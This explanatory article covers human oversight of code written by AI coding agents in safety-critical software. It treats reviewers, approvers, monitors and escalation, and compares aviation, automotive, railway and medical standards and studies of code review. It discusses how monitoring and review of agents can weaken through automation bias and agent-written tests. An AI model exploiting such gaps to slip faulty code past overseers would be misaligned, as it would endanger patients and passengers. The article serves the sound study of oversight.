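# Human oversight of AI-generated code in safety-critical software: reviewers, approvers, monitors and escalation

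## AI-written code and the four roles people take in checking it

Human oversight of AI-generated code is the work people do to find and stop errors in programs written by an AI model. It matters most for safety-critical software, which can cause death, injury or serious damage if it fails. Examples include the programs in medical pumps, car brakes and railway signals. AI-generated code increasingly comes from coding agents, which are AI models that plan a programming task, edit files, run commands and repeat these steps until they stop or someone stops them.

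People check an agent's work in four roles. A reviewer reads a change to the code and judges whether it is correct. An approver permits or refuses an action, a merge into the shared code, or a release. A monitor watches automated work or a running system and intervenes when something looks wrong. An escalation handler decides the cases that the automation passes up to a person. One engineer may fill several of these roles in an afternoon, but they are worth distinguishing because each gives the person different information and powers, and so a different chance of catching a given error.

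### How much code AI writes

At some leading AI firms, AI now writes most of the new code. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI wrote 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn.

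These percentages measure slightly different things. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, points out that some companies count new code while others count shipped code or AI-assisted work. Infobae notes that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" in its filing or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. Pichai described Google's AI-generated code as "approved by engineers", which leaves open whether the engineers read it line by line or approved it after looking only at the test results. The figures also describe technology companies, so they do not indicate AI's share of the software in a pump or a braking system.

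On an average day in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that they now spend more of their time directing and reviewing AI-generated work. Claude also does some of the reviewing. Engineers can keep up with only part of the increase by spending less time writing code and more time reading it. For the rest, they must read faster, read less of the code, or leave the reading to AI.

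Ordinary software companies show a milder form of the same pressure. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed work records from more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. After coding agents arrived, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for checking before they join the shared code) rose by 23%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The average time from submitting a request to merging it rose by 49%, and the share of requests in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled. That increase could mean that agents' code has more faults or that reviewers treat it more strictly, and the figure alone can't show which.

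### One change, from requirement to bedside

An infusion pump pushes medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate and sounds an alarm for problems such as a blocked tube or air in the tube. A hypothetical manufacturer wants nurses to be able to silence an alarm while they deal with its cause. The requirement is that pressing the silence key mutes the current alarm for two minutes, but an alarm with a different cause still sounds at once.

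An engineer hands this requirement to a coding agent. Some of the checking happens before the agent writes anything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that many set limits in advance. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with the agent and cut the task into pieces small enough to test. The pump engineer might bar the agent from the files that control the motor. This is preparation for the four roles more than a fifth role, because it determines how much people will have to check later.

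The agent then reads the existing alarm code, edits it and runs commands. At some steps, the engineer gets a permission prompt, which is a request for consent to one command or file change. The engineer acts as an approver by answering it. GitLab (2026), a company whose platform hosts code and runs agents, states that Google trained its Gemini 4 Argon model to pause for confirmation before an irreversible step. As a monitor, the engineer can also watch the agent's log of actions as it grows and stop the run.

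Suppose the agent mistakenly stores a single "muted until" time for the whole pump, where the requirement calls for a separate one for each alarm. If a nurse silences a blocked-tube alarm and air enters the tube thirty seconds later, the pump stays quiet for another minute and a half. The agent also writes two tests. One checks that the silence key stops the sound, and the other checks that the sound returns after two minutes. Both pass, because neither sets off a second alarm during the mute.

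The agent's work goes into a pull request (called a merge request in GitLab). A server reruns the tests and shows the result beside the diff, a display of the lines that the change removes and adds. A reviewer who compares the code with the requirement has a good chance of noticing the single timer, but may well miss it if they compare the code with the agent's summary instead ("adds a two-minute mute"), because the code does exactly that. If the reviewer asks for a correction, the agent produces a new version. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to reread the whole change after each round, since the agent might have altered other places too.

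Before the change joins the shared code, it must pass the merge gate, a set of conditions such as an approval and passing tests. The reviewer often gives this approval, but approving is a separate decision from reviewing. Later the manufacturer gathers many merged changes into a new version, and another approver decides whether it may go into pumps. This approver may never open the diff, and works from test reports from real pumps, a list of known faults, and a record of how the team dealt with each hazard. A bench test with two alarms inside two minutes would expose the fault at this point, if the team had included one.

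Hospitals then install the version and nurses use it, which exposes patients to the fault. A monitor at the manufacturer follows pump logs and complaints, and can halt the rollout or have the version withdrawn. To find the fault, the monitor would need logs that record both the air in the tube and the missing sound, and a reason to compare them.

Escalation means passing a case from the automation to a person, and it can occur at any of these stages. The requirement does not specify whether a blockage that gets worse during the mute counts as a new alarm, so the agent may stop and ask. Alternatively, a company rule may send every change in the alarm code to a safety engineer. Whoever receives the case has to decide what the pump should do, which they cannot determine from the code.

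### What each role sees and can do

The table shows how the roles apply to the pump. Approval has two rows because consenting to one command and signing off a release have little in common in practice. The times are rough illustrations.

| Role | What the person sees | Question they answer | Power | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The diff, the requirement, test results, the agent's summary | Is this code correct? | Ask for alterations or reject the change | Minutes to days, before the merge | Comments and a verdict on the pull request |
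| Approver of an action | One command or file change | May the agent do this now? | Allow or refuse | Seconds, while the agent waits | A log entry, if the tool keeps one |
| Approver of a merge or release | Review verdicts, test reports, known faults | Is the evidence good enough to go ahead? | Permit, refuse or postpone | Minutes for a merge, days or weeks for a release | A named decision tied to one version |
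| Monitor | The agent's action log and written reasoning; after release, pump logs and complaints | Is something going wrong? | Pause or stop the agent; halt or withdraw a version | Seconds to minutes during a run; years once pumps are in use | Logs of events and interventions |
| Escalation handler | The case and the reason it came up | What should happen here? | Decide, change the requirement, or send the work back | Hours or days if the work can wait, far less if a running system cannot | The decision and its reasons |

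People in these roles may not use all the oversight the role allows. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored their agents, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unless prompted. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took abnormally long. Intervening was also awkward, and one developer found that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so the only thing that worked was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The researchers suspect that monitoring was rare because the developers delegated small, quick tasks and could simply check the result. That explanation fits less well with agents that work through long tasks, yet GitLab promotes such an agent by saying that engineers can "spend their time reviewing results instead of monitoring runs".

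If monitoring drops away, the reviewer has to catch more of the problems, and there is a lot of code to read. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared agents' solutions with the reference solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and found the agents' versions consistently longer. Some of the interviewed developers read less by treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One of them argued that with guaranteed good tests nobody would need to look at the code at all. Another developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly how the code worked.

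A reviewer who read only the plan and the tests would miss the fault in the pump, because it occurs in a case that neither covers. The plan specifies a two-minute mute, and the tests confirm it. The interviews cannot show how often this happens in medical software, because the participants worked in fields such as advertising experiments, financial technology and data storage, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same large company.

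### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A check's detection rate is the share of faulty items it stops, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it stops. Together they describe how well the check works, and they apply to any of the four roles, whether the items are code changes, commands or whole releases.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty. The reviewer rejects 30 changes, of which 10 are faulty. The detection rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and the other 10 faulty changes go through. The other 20 rejected changes are sound, so the false-alarm rate is 20 out of 980, or about 2%. The approval rate, the share of changes the reviewer lets pass, is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%.

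Companies can read the approval rate straight off their records, which makes it a tempting measure. But it depends only on how many changes the reviewer rejects, and not on which ones. Three very different reviewers can have the same rate:

| Faulty changes among the 30 rejected | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty changes let through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 10 in 980 (1.0%) | 0 | 97% |
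| 10 | 50% | 20 in 980 (2.0%) | 10 | 97% |
| 0 | 0% | 30 in 980 (3.1%) | 20 | 97% |

An approval rate can at most set an upper limit on the share of faulty changes a reviewer caught. A reviewer who approves 99% of these 1,000 changes rejects only 10, so they can have caught at most half of the 20 faulty ones. Calculating even this limit requires knowing how many changes were faulty.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, has a related weakness. Wang and colleagues define the verifiability of an agent's output as the expected agreement between a person's judgement and the true answer, and offer accuracy as one way to measure that agreement. Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer who catches half the faults is right about 10 faulty and 960 sound ones, an accuracy of 97%. Someone who approves everything unread is right about all 980 sound changes and scores 98%. When faults are rare,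 approving everything can therefore score higher than a useful check. Missed faults and false alarms need separate figures, particularly when their consequences differ as much as they do for a pump, where a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time and a missed fault may injure a patient.

The detection rate is harder to measure because someone has to know which changes were faulty. Researchers can plant known faults and count how many a reviewer finds. A company can also wait for failures in use and trace each one back to the change that caused it, but this misses faults that haven't yet caused a failure, and failures in safety-critical software can cause serious harm.

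### Automation bias and independence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough. Reviewers with this bias catch fewer errors, but the procedure still looks intact because they open the change and click "approve". Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of it when developers worked with unfamiliar material. One said of code that used a library they had never worked with, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That developer read the code but lacked the knowledge to tell a correct line from one that only looked correct. A rule requiring a person to read every line would not have supplied that knowledge.

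Independence means that whoever verifies a piece of work did not produce it. Stricter forms also require the verifier to belong to a separate part of the organisation. Safety standards require more independence as the possible harm grows, because people who check their own work tend to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

The same applies to an agent that tests its own code. Wang and colleagues argue that when AI produces both the code and the tests, the tests no longer count as independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they capture what was wanted. In the pump case, the agent took "mute the alarm" to mean every alarm, and based both the timer and its tests on that reading. The requirement mentions a second alarm, so a tester who had seen only the requirement would have had a reason to set one off.

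## What safety standards require of the people who check code

Safety standards grade software by the harm its failure could do. Higher grades require more kinds of checks and more independence between the people who write the code and the people who check it. These rules apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code, but most were written before coding agents existed, on the assumption that developers are people.

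Much of the shared vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The assessor, who judges whether the system is safe enough, can be any independent person at SIL 1 but must come from an independent organisation at SIL 4. SIL 2 and SIL 3 each allow a choice between two neighbouring grades of independence, and a novel or unusually complex design is a reason to choose the stricter one. Committees have adapted IEC 61508 for cars (ISO 26262) and railways (EN 50716), but aviation's standards developed separately.

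### Aviation: software levels and independent checks

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The European edition is called ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) says manufacturers may use other methods. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C, however, must meet every objective for the level of its software.

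The level comes from a separate safety assessment of what a failure could do to the aircraft. An objective is a result the team has to demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with its requirements. Some objectives need an independent check. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, counts them as follows:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
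|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Other published counts are three lower in the last column for levels A to D, but the pattern is the same. From Level A to Level C, the total falls by only 9, while the number with independence falls by 25. The top three levels therefore differ much more in who does the checking than in what is checked.

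At Level D, the team doesn't have to review the source code. It tests the finished program against the high-level requirements, which describe what the software should do as a whole. The FAA circular also leaves source code out of the data that define the approved design at this level. A manufacturer could therefore comply even if an agent wrote a Level D function and nobody read the code.

DO-178C's independence requirement is fairly modest. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a toolmaker's summary of the standard and its companion guidance, explains that the verifier must be someone other than the developer but can work for the same company and the same boss. A tool may replace the verifier if it does an equivalent job. The person who wrote the source code may also write tests based on high-level requirements, but someone else must write the tests based on low-level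 requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly.

DO-178C also separates reviews from analyses. A review is a person's judgement of a document or piece of code, often made with a checklist. An analysis produces evidence that others can repeat, such as a calculation of a function's longest possible running time. Automation bias mainly threatens reviews, because a timing calculation gives the same result however much the engineer trusts the agent.

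The team derives its tests from the requirements and then measures how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level C the tests must run every statement, and at Level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "sound the alarm if there is air in the tube and the alarm is not muted", three tests are enough: air with no mute, no air with no mute, and air with a mute. Measuring coverage reveals code that the tests never reached, but not code that is missing. In the infusion pump from the previous section, the agent left out the separate timer for each alarm, so a coverage report would have had no line to mark as untested.

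Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructed DO-178C's implicit argument that compliant software is safe enough. They observed that the argument relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. A reviewer can therefore correctly find that code complies with a requirement that is itself wrong. They also found it difficult to discern the standard's warrants, the reasons a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. This makes it harder to decide whether a human review of agent-written code supplies the same assurance as a review of a colleague's work.

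Aviation software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether software safety standards "work", or even what that would mean. DO-178C does not set a minimum detection rate for reviewers, so a manufacturer can show that the right person reviewed the right file without knowing what share of the faults that person would have found.

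### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is the evidence a manufacturer needs before it can rely on a tool's output without a separate check. In aviation, the rules are in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* explains that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires, unless people verify the output through the standard's own verification process. AdaCore, which makes programming tools, says the aim was to encourage automation where a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces.

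The rigour depends on the software level and on what the tool could do wrong. The FAA circular gives five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also uses its results to justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
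| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A coding agent whose output nobody verifies belongs in the top row. At TQL-1, the toolmaker has to document and verify the tool about as rigorously as the Level A software, starting from requirements that describe the tool's behaviour. It is hard to see how a large AI model could meet that standard, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers could trace line by line, so the practical route is to verify the agent's output.

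An AI reviewer belongs in one of the lower rows and is subject to much lighter requirements. This is reasonable as long as other checks can catch what it misses, but less so if an AI model also wrote the code, because the two may make the same mistake.

### Cars: ASIL grades, inspections and tool confidence

ISO 26262 grades risks in cars by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Engineers rate the severity of the possible injury from 1 to 3, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters from 1 to 4, and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm from 1 to 3. The standard lists the level for each combination in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For example, engineers might rate a fault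 that could make a car brake fully on a motorway 3, 4 and 3, which is ASIL D.

The standard then recommends methods for checking each unit of software. These are some of them, with "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation either way:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
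| Static code analysis (a tool examines the code without running it) | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification (mathematical proof) | o | o | + | + |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC coverage | + | + | + | ++ |

In a walk-through, the author explains the code to colleagues step by step. An inspection follows a formal procedure, usually with a checklist and a moderator. AI agents explain their own work fluently, and a reviewer who follows an agent's summary through the code is doing something close to a walk-through, which ISO 26262 recommends at ASIL A and B but not at C and D.

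ISO 26262 sets grades of independence for the people who carry out its "confirmation measures", which are reviews of key safety documents, an audit of the process and a final assessment of whether the product is safe enough. At the lowest grade, I0, the measure is advisable but optional, and anyone who carries it out must be someone other than the author. I1 also makes the measure compulsory. At I2 the checker must come from outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior. At I3 the checker must also be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority over the release. The final assessment needs I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. Under these rules an assessor can be independent without ever reading the code, so the assessment can't make up for a reviewer who skimmed it.

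Engineers assign a tool's confidence level in two steps. They first ask whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If they can argue that it couldn't, the tool impact is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. They then rate their confidence that the rest of the process will prevent or detect the tool's mistakes as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (anything lower). A tool with TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level TCL1 and needs no qualification. TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3.

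A coding agent has TI2 because it can introduce an error. Whether it needs qualification therefore depends on the checks that follow. A company that claims TD1 because an engineer reviews every change is making a claim about that engineer's detection rate. ISO 26262 gives no figure for "high confidence", but the hypothetical reviewer in the previous section, who caught 10 faults out of 20, would be a weak basis for that confidence. The company would need to include other checks, such as static analysis and tests by someone else, and show that they catch the kinds of error the agent makes.

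If the agent is classified as TCL3 on an ASIL D project, the standard highly recommends either validating the tool or using one that its maker developed to a safety standard. The standard gives less weight to evidence from past use at this level, and that evidence is valid only for the version of the tool it came from. A team that changes its AI model every few months would have to collect that evidence again after each change.

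### Railways and medical devices

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, divides the work among named roles. They include the implementer, who writes the code; the tester; the verifier, who checks that each stage of the work follows correctly from the last; and the validator, who judges whether the finished software does what its users need. An assessor then gives a separate opinion. At the lower integrity levels, one person can hold more of these roles. At the highest levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4, the implementer of a component can't also test or verify it, and the project manager can't overrule the validator's verdict. The standard is closer than the aviation rules to the four roles in oversight of coding agents because it protects some of the checkers from a manager who wants to ship.

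Railway engineers also sort tools into the three classes in IEC 61508. T1 tools, such as a text editor that generates no code, can't affect the program by themselves. T2 tools, such as test software, may miss a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can end up in the program. A coding agent is T3 if it writes code and T2 if it only comments on it. An editor therefore moves from T1 to T3 when its maker adds an AI assistant that writes code, even if the engineers think of it as the same editor.

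IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, defines three safety classes. Class A software can't contribute to an injury, Class B could contribute to a minor one, and Class C could contribute to death or serious injury. Safeguards outside the software can lower the class. Air that reaches a patient's bloodstream can kill, so the pump's alarm code is Class C unless the pump has another protection against air in the tube.

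For Class C software, the manufacturer must set acceptance criteria for each unit and verify that the unit meets them. Where relevant to the design, the criteria must cover matters such as the correct sequence of events, fault handling and behaviour at boundaries. One alarm sounding while another is muted is a sequence of events, so a careful team would have a reason to test it. But IEC 62304 has no equivalent of the I0 to I3 scale, and the manufacturer decides who does the checking. The engineer who prompted the agent could also verify its work. A manufacturer that wants independent verification for a pump has to add its own rule requiring it.

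### An agent writes a Level A function

In a hypothetical airliner, a Level A function limits how far the rudder can turn. Faster air puts more load on the rudder, so the limit tightens as airspeed rises. Two sensors measure the airspeed. Under the low-level requirement, the function uses the higher reading if the two differ by more than 10 knots, and their average otherwise. An engineer gives this requirement to an agent that has no tool qualification.

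The agent's code subtracts the second reading from the first and checks whether the result is more than 10. With readings of 250 and 180 knots, the result is 70 and the function correctly uses 250. If the readings are swapped, the result is −70, so the function uses the average, 215 knots, and lets the rudder turn further than is safe at 250 knots.

Because nobody has qualified the agent, people must verify its code as if a colleague had written it. DO-178C does not settle who the developer is when an agent writes the code. The cautious interpretation is that the developer is the engineer who gave the agent the task, so another person has to do the independent checks. That person compares the code with the requirement and with the software's architecture. Someone other than the code's author writes the low-level tests, and an independent person confirms that the tests cover the requirement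 and achieve MC/DC. A tester who reads "differ by more than 10 knots" has good reason to test with each of the two readings as the higher one, which would expose the fault. The manufacturer avoids qualifying the agent at TQL-1, but it has as much verification work as before.

Suppose the same agent also writes the low-level tests. It tries readings of 250 and 180, which make the check true, and then 200 and 200, which make it false. Since the check contains only one condition, these two tests achieve full MC/DC. Both pass, and the coverage report shows 100%.

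If the agent counts as the code's author, this arrangement conflicts with the rule that the author may not write the low-level tests. According to LDRA's summary, the rule is meant to prevent one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. A company might argue that a new session or a different AI model is a different author, but a new session of the same model has the same training and could easily misread the requirement in the same way. A different model might reduce that risk, but the standard provides no way to measure by how much. It is safer for a person to choose the sensor readings and expected results, and for the agent to turn them into test code. The tests are then based on a person's interpretation of the requirement, though a person still has to check that the test code follows it.

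If the agent does the review, whether it needs qualification depends on whether a person verifies that review. A person could do that only by reading the code again, in which case the AI review is an extra check and needs no qualification. If the AI review replaces the human review, the tool needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the manufacturer also uses its result to justify cutting some of the tests. Even at TQL-5, someone has to state what the tool is supposed to do and show that it does so in the setting where the team uses it. For a conventional checker, this statement might be "reports every division where the divisor could be zero". It is much harder to write one for an AI model that comments on whatever it notices in the code, because nobody can list the errors it will always catch.

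In car software, the same changes would weaken the argument for TD1, because the tests and the review would no longer be separate ways to catch the agent's mistakes. The railway standard separates the implementer from the tester, so the changes would raise the same problem there as in aviation. IEC 62304 would allow one engineer and one agent to do all the writing and checking if the manufacturer set suitable criteria and could show that the code met them.

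### What regulators have said about AI-generated code

Most recent official work on AI concerns models inside a product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway. Such models raise different problems from an agent that writes ordinary code. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) notes that standards such as DO-178C assume deterministic behaviour and logic that engineers can verify, which a learning system may lack. An agent's code usually meets that assumption, because it is a conventional program that people can read and test. The agent itself is unpredictable, but it is used during development and is not part of the product.

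In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. If an organisation relies on the output for safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. The paper discusses AI tools in general and does not mention code, but its reasoning is essentially that of DO-330. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The warning is about people who use AI systems in aviation, but it applies equally to a reviewer who approves an agent's code without reading it.

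More specific guidance may follow, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a separate item of work for 2024 to 2027. The agency's other recent proposals deal mainly with AI in aviation operations. In June, it released a draft of its AI Concept Paper (EASA, 2026) that extends the guidance to systems whose human user may be remote or absent.

ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the engineering body SAE and EUROCAE, is also about AI inside the aircraft. It covers software or hardware items that contain machine-learning models, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). The RTCA and EUROCAE user group for DO-178C publishes papers that clarify that standard but are not official policy. None of the 26 paper titles on the public list in RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software* mentions AI-generated code. The nearest ones concern compilers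 and tool qualification.

The FAA's AI roadmap distinguishes models that finish learning before they enter service from models that keep learning in use, so it too deals with AI in the aircraft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on "AI-enabled device software functions", meaning medical device functions that use an AI model. Having an AI agent write the code for a pump's alarm would not make the alarm such a function.

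The most direct work at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the draft of ISO 22440, a standard on AI and functional safety. The draft includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety applications. The final wording could matter a great deal to manufacturers that want to rely on an AI reviewer.

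Aviation regulators could come to accept new standards of this kind. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3* (2024) describes twenty criteria for judging whether another standard could replace DO-178C, and a plan to test the criteria on ISO 26262. The two agencies expect the criteria to help with new technologies as well.

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the SAE World Congress, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of large language models in safety engineering by impact, autonomy and observability (how easily people can examine the model's output). Impact and observability resemble tool impact and tool error detection in ISO 26262. They add autonomy, which suits coding agents because an agent that edits forty files unprompted leaves more to check than one that completes a line. Thomas and Wagner conclude that the models offer substantial benefits but are a significant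 source of risk without safeguards. They warn against engineers rejecting useful tools without good reason or trusting them too much. The paper analyzes possible uses, so it doesn't measure how many errors the safeguards would catch.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They also need to remain aware of automation bias. Of the four roles, the article mostly covers monitors and people who decide whether to act on an output, and it contains no rules for code review.

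The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties apply later. Article 14 was originally to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

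Article 14 seldom applies to coding tools because whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. A system can count as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. A coding agent helps to make the pump but is not part of it, and the alarm code it writes is ordinary software. A system can also count as high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, which does not include writing programs. The list does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so a coding tool could fall within it if a company used the tool to evaluate its engineers' performance.

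Even for AI inside a product, Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains. The Act leaves those to sector laws, which have to take the Act's requirements into account. In aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. But Article 14 could apply directly to an AI model that adjusts the dose in an infusion pump, and the nurse using the pump would then need a way to override the model.

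## The reviewer: what people find when they read generated code

Under the safety standards, a manufacturer has to show who reviewed the code and how, but not what share of its faults the reviewer found. Experiments with planted faults give some idea of that share for human-written code. For code written by agents, there is less evidence about that share than about how and how often people read the code and what faults were found later. Nearly all of the evidence on agents' code comes from software that is not safety-critical.

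### From Fagan's inspection to the pull request

Formal code review started as a meeting, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A typical team consisted of a moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and the tester. Each first studied the code alone. In the meeting, one person paraphrased it piece by piece, and the others interrupted whenever something looked wrong. The team noted each error, the programmer fixed it later, and the moderator checked the fix. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the code, the team inspected all of it again.

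Fagan reported that inspections found 82% of the errors discovered during the development of one business program of about 4,400 lines. The true share was lower if some errors were never discovered, and the figure covers both design and code inspections.

Pull request review today is much lighter. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an alternative to inspection without the structured meetings and defined roles. One or more reviewers read the diff when it suits them and comment on particular lines, and the author replies or changes the code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages: finding out what the change is for, inspecting it, discussing and revising it, and deciding whether to merge it.

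Agents change these stages because the reviewer is often the person who gave the agent its task. That person already knows what the change is for, so the first stage is shorter. The discussion becomes a series of new versions, each of which the reviewer may accept only provisionally. But if an engineer misunderstood the requirement for the infusion pump's mute function when writing the prompt, the same engineer would probably misunderstand it again in the review.

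In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 changes that people made during reviews. About three quarters concerned maintainability, such as structure, naming and documentation, and about one quarter fixed something that the program did wrong. Reviewers raise similar issues with code written by AI agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, restructuring, style, testing and security as well as correctness.

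A lively discussion on a pull request is weak evidence that someone checked the logic. It also doesn't meet ISO 26262's definition of an inspection. To make its pull requests count as inspections, a carmaker would probably have to add a moderator and a checklist.

### Detection rates in experiments

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Larissa Braz and her colleagues asked 146 people to review a code change that failed to check its input properly, a common weakness that can let an attacker run commands on a database. They told the participants who missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Some found it on the second look, but 60 never did, so the final detection rate was 59%.

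*Less Is More* (Braz et al., 2022), a study with 150 participants, reported that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the faults in the change.

Both experiments used short changes and security faults, so the percentages may not apply to alarm logic, but the effect of the instruction probably does. If the pump's manufacturer asks a reviewer to "review this change", the reviewer has no particular reason to imagine two alarms in a row. A reviewer asked to look for any situation in which the pump stays silent when it should sound is more likely to think of that case.

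Review speed also matters. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed records from a training programme in which engineers reviewed their own small programs. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. The reviewers were not independent, but they knew the code and had time to read it, and they still missed a large share of the defects. Neither this study nor the experiments by Braz and colleagues involved code written by agents.

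### What goes wrong in agents' code

Older AI models had a recognisable pattern of mistakes. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with the output of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder in more than 500,000 samples. The AI-generated code was simpler and more repetitive, and it had more unused elements, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code had more maintainability problems. But these models wrote isolated functions from short descriptions and did not run tests or correct themselves as an agent does.

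With agents, the differences between products are larger than the difference between AI and people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests to public projects on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, from December 2024 to July 2025. He recorded which merged changes a project later reverted, meaning that it undid them:

| Author of the change | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
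|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human one. The measure is rough, because Kraishan counted a change as reverted whenever a commit message mentioned a revert for the file it altered most. This can include reversals of other changes, and it misses faults that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. People also give different agents different tasks.

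Kraishan found suspicious security patterns, such as a password written into the code, in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, though its changes were also far longer than the others. Such a pattern may be harmless, and a fault like the one in the pump matches no pattern. All of these products have since moved to newer models, so the table doesn't show which agent is safest now.

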